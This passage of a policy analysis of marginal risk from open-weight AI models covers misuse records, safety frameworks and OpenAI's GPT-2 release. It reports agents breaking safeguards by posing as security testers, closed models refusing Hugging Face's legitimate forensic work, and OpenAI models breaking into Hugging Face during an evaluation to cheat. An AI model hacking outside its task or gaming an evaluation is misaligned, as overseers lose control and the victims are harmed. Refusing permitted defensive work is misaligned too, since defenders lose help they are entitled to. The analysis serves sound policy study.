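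In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed without understanding why it is dangerous, so such tests may overstate its skill at finding new flaws. Irregular had seen the same in closed models, so memorisation inflates scores for both and may not change the gap between open and closed models much.

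The software around a model also affects its performance. On a set of 59 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 28 and a version of Claude Opus with specialised tools solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Its ranges have no defenders who respond to an attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so finishing one is easier than breaking into a well-protected company.

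### The gap that attackers face

CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure the most those models can do. That makes their comparison right for estimating the head start of defenders with special access, but not for estimating what a release adds for criminals, who get the closed models with the filters on. An open-weight model's safeguards are cheaper and easier to remove or bypass. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude.

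Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, even though it trails the best closed models. Their tests support this claim about capability but don't estimate how much harm would result.

A commentary that Lawfare published in July drew a different conclusion from the short gap, arguing that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on making computer systems more secure. Whether a few months' delay justifies a restriction depends partly on how quickly defenders can use the time. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too, and an open model may be the best one available to defenders whom Anthropic did not invite into Glasswing.

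## What misuse and what defensive use of open models have been recorded?

Tests estimate how a model could help a criminal. Charities, journalists and security companies have also documented some of what people have done with AI models, but their record has large gaps.

### Sexual images of children and adults

Defenders of openness tend to concede that people have done serious harm with open-weight image generators. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of these generators in 2021 and 2022 as a step change in the making of abusive images.

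The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. It publishes the most regular figures:

| Realistic AI-generated material found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 |

IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) emphasises a 26,385% increase in AI-generated videos. Images and videos together rose by only about 15% from 2024 to 2025, apparently because offenders moved from still images to video. The 2024 total is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the 2025 figure from the two-year total of 15,036 in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The IWF placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

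Still images have since increased again. The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). AI-generated material remains a small share of what the IWF handles, and the charity warns that its counts depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

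These figures do not separate open models from closed ones. The IWF's analysts say that offenders started using several open-source video generators as soon as developers released them in 2025, but the charity does not record this systematically. If the analysts are right, a new release can add harm even when older open models are already available.

Customised models are stronger evidence about open weights. The IWF examined one dark web forum in December 2025 and found 202 of them, including some that reproduced the faces of known victims. Most such models are small files that modify a larger image generator, and offenders can swap them privately and use them offline. To use these files freely, an offender needs a generator that nobody else controls, and published weights provide one.

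In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many of the models were meant for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

People also make such images with closed models. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's closed model, altered photographs of real women on the social network X to make the women appear undressed. xAI then restricted the feature, which the developer of a downloadable model could not have done. The IWF has also found chatbot websites that let users generate illegal images. The operators of these sites might be running open models, so an image made through an online service did not necessarily come from a closed model.

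### Hacking, propaganda and military research

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had attacked an Asian government over four days. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a series of actions by itself. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that the agents extracted scores of officials' passwords, took personnel records from Taiwan's justice ministry and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. The attackers obtained more than 2,500 personnel records, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Dream said the agents also looked for new techniques online and corrected their own mistakes.

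Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers abroad had combined manual work with AI agents, but said the agencies had dealt with the attack. The ministry did not blame China, although CyberScoop said the hackers were suspected to be Chinese. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, told Reuters that a capable person must still have chosen the targets and set the goal.

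The case is weaker evidence about open weights than it first appears. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers used open-source models, but the two products it named, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which give tools and instructions to a model that can be open or closed. The hackers also got past safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Someone with the weights could have removed the safeguards, so the hackers may have used a model on somebody else's service, or may just have found lying easier.

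Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model in another 2026 case. A Chinese-speaking hacker used Hermes with DeepSeek to find vulnerable computers, choose among known flaws and attempt attacks. All the automated attacks that Unit 42 could reconstruct failed, but the hacker manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

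DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own online service, so the attack would have been possible even if the company had never published them. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was more permissive than Western models. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to the hacker. The case suggests that a criminal blocked by one online service may switch to another, as well as to a model with open weights.

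In September 2025, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian influence operation, was probably running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. CopyCop filled fake news websites with AI-written articles. It had earlier used OpenAI's models, and running its own model meant that no AI company could close its account. The websites don't show how many readers believed the articles or how much less CopyCop would have published without Llama.

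Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers were not authorised, but it had no means of stopping them. The evidence was a research paper, and Reuters could not establish that the army had put the chatbot into service. Meta pointed out that the researchers had used very little training data.

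The episode shows that a rival state's researchers will ignore a licence. It is much weaker evidence of marginal risk, because China already had companies that could train language models, and its army could have built on one of their models.

### Recorded misuse of closed models

The best-documented large hacking campaigns involve a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers told the model that they were testing a client's defences, much the same lie as those in Taiwan had used.

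Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents monitored whether security software had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

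Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider. One affiliate broke into another software company and reached the data of about 200 of that company's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also described cases of fraud, surveillance and propaganda.

These campaigns did far more recorded damage than the attacks in Taiwan or those that Unit 42 described. Monitoring did not prevent all of the theft, because some of it happened before Anthropic intervened. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks.

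Anthropic found no misuse involving Fable or the Mythos models, its most capable ones, apart from one case of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It credits their additional safeguards with greatly reducing their use for harmful hacking. This is some evidence that control helps, but criminals had less opportunity to misuse these models than the older ones because Fable 5 came out late in the period and Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview.

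### Who can see misuse

By the number or size of recorded cases, closed models look more dangerous. As with the cases that the senators listed in 2023, though, the count depends on detection as well as on what happened:

**Recorded cases = actual cases × the share that someone detects and reports**

Suppose criminals misuse open and closed models 1,000 times each. If closed developers detect and report 20% of the cases involving their models, while outsiders discover 1% of the open-model cases, the record will contain 200 closed cases and 10 open ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real shares.

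The ways in which the cases above came to light suggest that the difference in detection is large:

| Case | Model or software | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Hermes and OpenClaw, with an unidentified model | Dream found the attackers' files in an online archive |
| Attacks by a Chinese-speaking hacker | DeepSeek, on DeepSeek's service | The hacker's agent accidentally exposed the hacker's files |
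| CopyCop's fake news | Llama 3, on private servers | Researchers studied the published websites |
| Chinese military chatbot | An early Llama model | The researchers published a paper |
| Russian espionage | Claude | Anthropic investigated the use of its own service |

Anthropic can look for misuse of its own models, but when people run open models on private systems, outsiders mostly learn of misuse only if a user makes a mistake or publishes the work. The recorded cases involving open models therefore over-represent careless attackers and people with no reason to hide.

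Anthropic announced in September that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude is closed.

The evidence on private use is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model. On a cybercrime forum, a user recommended Heretic, a tool that removes models' safeguards, to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Nobody has shown that either conversation led to a crime.

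Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 models altered with the method that Heretic automates, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts measure supply rather than misuse, since security researchers also use the altered models and many may have few users.

According to *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies respond to terrorism, has logged more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. These involved at least 11 different tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Because the record starts from attacks rather than models, it is less biased towards closed developers. However, the published total does not separate open tools from closed ones, and prosecutions often reveal what people did months or years earlier.

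The selection of cases also distorts the record. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel operations, so its report does not show what typical misuse looks like. Anthropic also benefits from appearing vigilant, and Dream and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks they describe.

Recorded cases establish that offenders use open image models to abuse children, that propagandists and military researchers have adapted open language models, and that criminals have used closed models in serious attacks. These findings hold however many cases remain hidden, but some estimate of that number is needed to compare rates of misuse or to infer from the few known cases that open language models have caused little harm.

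The absence of recorded misuse is stronger evidence when misuse would be more likely to be noticed. If each private plot had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 36% chance that none of 20 plots did. Finding no cases would then be weak evidence that there were none. A large epidemic or a long power cut would be hard to miss, whatever tool the attacker had used. The absence of such a disaster is therefore better evidence that nobody has yet caused one with an open model, though it does not show that nobody is trying.

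Investigators could fill some of the gaps. The IWF notes that AI-generated images sometimes contain data identifying the model and software that produced them. Checking a random sample would give a rough estimate of how much material comes from open models, although offenders often delete this data. Police could also record which models they find on seized computers.

### Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026

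The clearest recorded case of defence with an open model began with an attack on Hugging Face. The company explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network over a weekend, taken passwords and similar credentials, and gained access to some internal data.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker using leading closed models through commercial services. The requests had to include real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

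The company then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events and identify the credentials involved. This took hours, and the company said it would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open or a closed model. OpenAI later disclosed that the attacking agents were its own. Its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, to find information that would help them cheat. The models were closed, and no outsider had misused them. This weakens the idea that a developer's control is enough to keep a model safe, though it does not show that publishing those models would have been safer.

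Estimating how much GLM-5.2 helped, like estimating added harm, requires a comparison with the alternatives. Without the model, Hugging Face could have analysed the log more slowly, used an older open model or asked a closed provider for special access. The company estimates that AI saved days, which is very important when an attacker may still have valid passwords. A provider that verified investigators in advance might have given the same help, but Hugging Face would still have had to send it sensitive data.

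Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own systems before an attack.

Records of defensive use are also incomplete. A bank that uses an open model to fix a weakness in its systems has little reason to disclose it, and an attack that fails because of the fix may never be recorded.

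## Which value judgments does a marginal-risk estimate contain?

To estimate marginal risk from test scores and misuse records, an analyst has to choose a scenario to compare the release with, decide what to assume where evidence is missing, and decide whose losses to count. Two careful analysts can therefore start from the same evidence and publish different estimates.

### Why researchers use marginal risk

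Kapoor and colleagues wanted to separate the dangers that an open model creates from those that already exist, and to see whether existing defences would cope. They also wanted to stop analysts from assuming that closed models are safe, since comparing an open release with a closed one requires checking how well the closed model's safeguards work.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), calls the marginal-risk approach sensible in general. It notes that marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that the approach helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. A government that ignores what would happen anyway might impose many restrictions that prevent little harm.

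These reasons seem good to us whichever side one takes on open models, but they leave open what the comparison should be with.

### The baseline

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and analysts know how many serious attacks on water utilities would happen each year with and without the release. All the numbers are invented.

| World before the release | Attacks without the new model | Attacks with it | Added by the release |
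|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 20 | 37 | 17 |
| Closed models only | 24 | 38 | 14 |
| Closed models and a rival's open model | 39 | 40 | 1 |

The release nearly doubles the number of attacks compared with a world without AI, but adds almost none compared with a world that already has the rival's model. A critic could correctly report 17 additional attacks, and the company could correctly report 1.

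The rival can make the same defence. If the new model were already public, the rival's would add only 2 attacks, raising the total from 38 to 40. The two companies would then report adding 1 and 2 attacks, although their models together add 16, raising the total from 24 to 40. Neither estimate includes the other 13.

The right row depends on the question. To predict the consequences of this one release, an analyst should use the last row, if the rival's model really is available. A government writing a rule before either company has published should use the second, because the rule would bind both. Someone asking whether AI has made water supplies less safe should use the first. Analysts can fill in each row by measurement, but someone has to decide which question matters, and people in the dispute tend to pick the one that favours them.

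Developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use to measure marginal risk, according to a review in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. The paper compares two options, a world with roughly the technology of 2023 and a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. Readers learn little from a claim that a model poses "no significant marginal risk" unless they know the baseline.

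Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it compared the model with others that people could already use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, called this a "moving target" and objected that OpenAI had judged the result by its own internal rules, without outside oversight. Even an accurate comparison could become easier to pass each time a competitor published a stronger model.

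### Ten small increases

Suppose each of ten successive releases adds 10% to the risk that the previous one left. If R₀ is the risk at the start, the risk after n releases is:

**Rₙ = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ**

| Releases so far | Risk, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 2.59 |

If ten successive releases each raised the risk by a tenth, a starting risk of 1% a year would rise to about 2.6%. Every developer could correctly report an increase of only a tenth, because each would measure from the risk level after the previous release.

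The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this the "boiling frog" problem and argues that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further on open weights. It warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and it rejects making an open release depend on a comparison with earlier ones. A published model stays in the baseline permanently because nobody can withdraw it.

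A fixed limit would stop the growth. If a regulator allowed the risk to reach 1.5 times its starting level, four releases would pass and the fifth would fail, since it would bring the total to 1.61. But the fifth release raises the risk by the same proportion as the first. The regulator would refuse it because earlier releases had used up the allowance, and its developer might reasonably ask why those who publish first should get all of it. A limit on total risk therefore needs a rule for dividing the allowance among developers, and choosing that rule is a question of fairness.

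The example assumes that defences do not improve. Suppose instead that better security cuts the risk by 10% between releases. Each round then multiplies the risk by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and after ten rounds the risk is about 10% lower than at the start. Without the releases, it would have fallen to about 35% of the starting level, so the releases leave it 2.6 times as high as it would have been. A supporter of openness could say that people are safer than before, and an opponent could say that they are much less safe than they could have been. If open models produced some of the improvement in security, the figure of 2.6 is too high.

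### Safeguards that loosen when a rival publishes

Several developers' safety policies take competitors' conduct into account. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

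OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, has the most detailed clause, under which OpenAI may loosen its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

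OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified a new model under the existing framework, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The version of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. It replaced this text in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the main justification for the new version was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add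 protections while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, still addresses competitors, in an appendix on commitments related to them.

Meta's February 2025 framework included marginal risk in its definition of the "critical" threshold, which a model reached only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If that definition is read literally, two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that neither model had reached the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition.

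This kind of comparison is sometimes easy to defend. A developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) requires strong protection of unreleased weights but exempts models that are inferior to an open-weight model already available. A thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one that anybody can download. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models seems to permit this comparison for security but is less clear about whether developers may use it for safety measures.

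Loosening safeguards against misuse is harder to justify, because total risk stays the same only under conditions that often fail:

- Criminals have to know that the rival's model would help them. If they don't, loosening the safeguards on a better-known model gives them something new.
- Switching has to be easy. Running an open-weight model takes more effort than opening a chatbot.
- The two models must not be more useful together than either is alone.

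Accidents are different because they tend to increase with the number of users. A person who gets dangerous health advice from one chatbot is no better off because another chatbot gives the same advice. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

Because of these clauses, a company that publishes weights may affect how cautiously closed developers behave. In principle, the estimate for the release should count that effect as part of the harm that would happen with it. But an analyst would have to predict what several competitors will do in private, so we expect most estimates to leave it out.

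Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. They also compare the clauses to asbestos cases in which a worker was exposed at several mines and any two of the exposures would have caused the disease. Each employer could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some countries hold all of them liable. The 13 attacks on water utilities that neither company counted are similar.

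*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would think better of that laboratory because others were just as careless. In a reply to a critic, the author considers three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, compared with 96% if there were only two developers. Each developer therefore adds 3.2 percentage points to the risk, even though a disaster is almost certain.

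The arithmetic is correct, and "I added 3.2 points" is indeed a poor moral defence. But someone who wants to know whether stopping one developer would help still needs that figure, and it suggests that a useful rule would have to cover all three developers.

### The burden of proof

Analysts rarely have a figure for every threat, so they have to choose what to enter for the missing ones. In the earlier invented example, the release added between $7 million and $57 million of expected harm, depending on how much it raised the chance of an epidemic. An analyst who enters zero for that increase until somebody demonstrates one will report $7 million, while an analyst who enters the highest plausible value until somebody rules it out will report $57 million.

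Interpreting real evidence requires the same choice. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners were consistent with AI making no difference and with AI more than doubling the chance of success on a typical task. Someone who requires proof of danger will cite the first possibility, while someone who requires proof of safety will cite the second.

One way to avoid arguing about who must prove what is to let the stakes decide. Suppose a release would bring a net benefit of $50 million if the model is harmless and a net loss of $950 million if it is dangerous, and let p be the probability that it is dangerous. Publishing has a positive expected value only if:

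**(1 − p) × 50 > p × 950, which means p < 5%**

On this reasoning, a 6% chance of danger is enough to withhold the model, even though it is probably harmless. Many people would accept that for a company deciding about its own product. Someone who thinks the state may restrict people only after showing that harm is likely would reject it as a basis for law, much as we don't convict defendants merely because acquitting them has a slightly worse expected result. The calculation also assumes that the choice is final, but a developer can often wait or give vetted users access first.

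*Beyond the Binary*, which places the burden on the publisher, argues that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. That seems a little too strong. A catastrophe would have been hard to miss, so its absence is some evidence of safety, though only weak evidence about more capable models.

OpenAI has moved towards a similar rule for its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It admits that this slows releases. A fortnight later, OpenAI's leaders proposed that all companies should show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*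 (2026). The proposal did not specify who would enforce this.

A rule like that would probably be much harder for publishers of weights to satisfy than for developers of closed models, even though it sounds neutral between them. Tse and colleagues report that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a person with the weights can make. If "adequate" means that safeguards must survive those changes, the rule would come close to banning open models above the agreed level.

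### Rare catastrophes and frequent harms

In the same invented example, a small increase in the chance of an epidemic counted as $10 million of added harm. By that calculation, the increase is as bad as 10,000 people each losing $1,000 for certain.

Many people would not weigh fraud losses and epidemic losses equally. A society can compensate fraud victims and carry on, while a large epidemic might overwhelm the institutions that would help it recover. An analyst could reflect this by multiplying catastrophic harms by some weight, though no experiment can show which weight is right. With a weight of ten, the epidemic would count as $100 million instead of $10 million, and the total for the release would rise from $17 million to $107 million.

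One argument against the extra weight is that it multiplies the number analysts know least about, so a guess about an epidemic can outweigh harms that have already happened to identifiable people. Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest evidence of added risk for sexual images, a frequent harm. They left out scenarios in which AI itself takes control, calling them speculative.

Developers' policies mostly count only the most severe harms. OpenAI's framework tracks capabilities that could cause "severe harm", and Meta's thresholds covered only scenarios that might end in catastrophe. A company could follow either policy while publishing an image model that thousands of people use for abuse. The company might have other rules against that, but the harm would not count towards the threshold. So when a developer reports that a release is below its risk threshold, the claim may cover only the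 most severe harms.

### Whose harms and benefits count

Most of the people who gain from an open model are not the people it harms. A start-up that saves the cost of a subscription, for example, bears none of the loss to a woman whose photograph someone has altered with the model. Adding up gains and losses treats the result as acceptable if the total is positive, whether or not anyone compensates her. Someone who thinks people may not impose serious risks on others without their consent will object even to a large positive total.

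If analysts measure an attack by its financial loss, they give some people more weight than others. Shutting down a port in a rich country will then outweigh shutting down a hospital in a poor one. Government bodies also have a duty to their own citizens first, so an American official may count wider access abroad as a drawback where a Kenyan university counts it as a benefit.

Tse and colleagues include "societal resilience", a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, in their judgment of when a model is too risky. The same model can then be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. That makes sense for a service that a company offers country by country, but published weights reach every country at once, so the publisher has to decide whose resilience to judge by. Tse and colleagues don't say whether it should use its own country's, an average, or that of the places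 least able to defend themselves.

A marginal-risk estimate also leaves out benefits, so someone who uses it alone to decide values every benefit at zero. Policies also differ in how they treat benefits. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta weighed benefits when deciding about models below its critical threshold. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the company may lower the recommended security if the benefits of publishing weights outweigh the risks.

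### How far ahead to look

The invented estimates so far have covered one year, but a published model remains available for much longer. In the water utilities example with only closed models, the release would add 14 attacks a year. If a rival would have published a similar model six months later anyway, the release adds about 7 attacks, half a year's worth. If nobody else would have published one and the model stays useful to attackers for five years, the release adds 70.

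So a forecast about competitors changes the estimate tenfold. A company can sincerely believe that someone else would soon publish, but it also has an interest in believing it. If several companies hold that belief, each may publish because it expects the others to.

A model's danger can also change after release. Attackers find better ways of using it and connect it to new tools, while defenders repair their systems. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever something material changes, but if the new result is bad, the publisher can only warn people and help strengthen defences.

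How much weight to give later years is partly a value judgment. Economists often discount future losses, so a harm in ten years counts for less than the same harm today. There are good reasons to discount money, but it is much less clear that an injury matters less because it happens later. An analyst who looks only one year ahead in effect gives no weight to any harm after that.

### How much added harm is acceptable

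Even with a complete estimate, a developer would need to judge how much added risk is acceptable before deciding whether to publish. OpenAI's policy refers to an increase in risk that is not "meaningful", and Anthropic's 2025 text refers to a "small" increase. Williams and colleagues argue that companies would need to define such terms before they could claim to meet them.

A relative limit and an absolute limit allow different amounts of added risk. A 10% increase adds one in ten million to a risk of one in a million, but one in a hundred to a risk of one in ten. A percentage limit therefore allows the largest absolute increases where the risk is already highest.

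European transport regulators have a principle, called GAMAB after its French initials, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. It is stricter than most AI policies because it allows no increase in risk. It also treats the existing level of danger as acceptable, which is reasonable for railways with a long safety record but less obviously so for AI models that few people had judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as choosing between marginal comparisons and fixed historical standards. A fixed standard keeps the baseline from drifting upward, but somebody has to choose the year, and a limit set in 2023 may become impossible to meet if others ignore it.

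Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones of the same ability, since the publisher cannot step in later. That follows if the aim is to keep total harm the same in both cases. A supporter of openness could agree with them on every measurement and still answer that the benefits of open weights are also larger, so society should tolerate more harm.

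A reader might also find a developer's limit sensible and still object to the developer setting it. At present, a developer that considers publishing weights generally decides for itself how much added risk to impose on everyone else. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders say that society should decide how far AI may surpass human abilities.

### Liberty and dispersed power

Some supporters of openness reject estimates of extra attacks as a way to decide whether weights should be released. Some may argue that if publishing weights is a form of speech, a person doesn't need to show that it does more good than harm, just as an author doesn't need to before publishing a book. Others value dispersed power because they don't want a few companies to be in a position to dominate others, even if those companies behave well.

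An assessment of open models can count some of their effects on who holds power. Kapoor and colleagues list wider decision-making power among the benefits of open models, because users can change what an open model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this alone. How far openness spreads power is partly an empirical question, and they doubt that it would do much to reduce concentration among the firms that supply chips and computing. Even if researchers could measure all of these effects, there would be no agreed way to weigh a smaller share of power for the largest firms against an additional attack on a hospital.

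People who say that liberty cannot be traded at all usually accept some limit when the harm is extreme. Most defenders of free speech, for example, would let a government stop someone from publishing working instructions for a pandemic virus. Anyone who accepts such a limit needs to know whether a model is near it. An estimate of added harm is relevant to them only for that question, so small differences below the limit do not matter.

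Someone who accepts no limit on the right to publish can ignore the estimate when asking what the state may forbid. A developer with that right must still decide whether publishing is wise or decent. A company could oppose any legal restriction on weights and still withhold its own model because it thinks the added harm would be too great.

Arguments from rights can also favour restriction. Özcan and colleagues say that, unless safeguards and standards improve, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". A better estimate of an experiment's average result does not address the objection that people were included without their consent. A woman who appears in a sexual deepfake can likewise say that someone has wronged her, however many people found the same model useful.

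### Which objections defeat the method?

Marginal-risk estimates can still be useful when analysts disagree about the baseline. An analyst can report the result against two or three baselines, as in the table of attacks, to show how much the choice matters. Analysts can also vary how they treat gaps in the evidence, how far ahead they forecast and how much weight they give to catastrophes. Kapoor and colleagues already ask analysts to state their uncertainties and assumptions, though it would help to separate the two. "We assume that a rival will publish within six months" is a forecast that can turn out wrong, while "We count only harms that kill many people" is a value judgment that analysts should label as one.

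The problem of small increases is more serious because it undermines the rule that a release is acceptable whenever its marginal risk is low. Ten developers can all follow that rule while the total risk more than doubles. Publishing the assumptions behind each estimate would not prevent this. Someone also has to track the total risk against a fixed starting point, and no single developer is well placed to do so. Companies could agree to share the task, but a government body with access to all of their tests seems better suited to it.

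*Marginal risk is BS* makes a sound objection to using a marginal-risk estimate as an excuse, but the objection doesn't apply to using it to measure how much a company changes the outcome. How far the company is to blame is a separate question. Claims that a right is absolute make the estimate irrelevant to some decisions, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Marginal-risk estimates are least useful when the danger depends on rare events, because they may then consist almost entirely of the analyst's assumptions. Even an analyst who states all of those assumptions may have nothing to offer someone who starts from different ones. For epidemics, an honest estimate may range from no added harm to a great deal, and a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights would then be relying mainly on a view about who bears the burden of proof.

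## Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-2 and later publish the weights of gpt-oss?

OpenAI has been on both sides of the dispute. It withheld GPT-2 in 2019, published it nine months later, kept its new language models closed for more than five years, and then published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It explained most of these decisions publicly, so readers can compare its reasons over time.

### The staged release of GPT-2

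OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write several coherent paragraphs. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model because it was concerned about malicious uses. OpenAI's final report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists the uses the company had feared: generating fake news, impersonating people in emails, and filling social media with abusive posts.

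OpenAI chose a staged release, publishing the model in steps with time between them to look for harm.

| 2019 | Number of weights | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

Larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI could study a small one before deciding whether to release the next. The samples let outsiders start building detectors for versions they could not yet download. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, describes this staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

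OpenAI also worked with four research groups, some of which got the larger versions of GPT-2 early. Under its standard agreement, a partner had to report every four weeks and could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The Stanford survey pointed out that researchers in such arrangements may fear losing access if they report unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

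### What OpenAI and its partners learned between the steps

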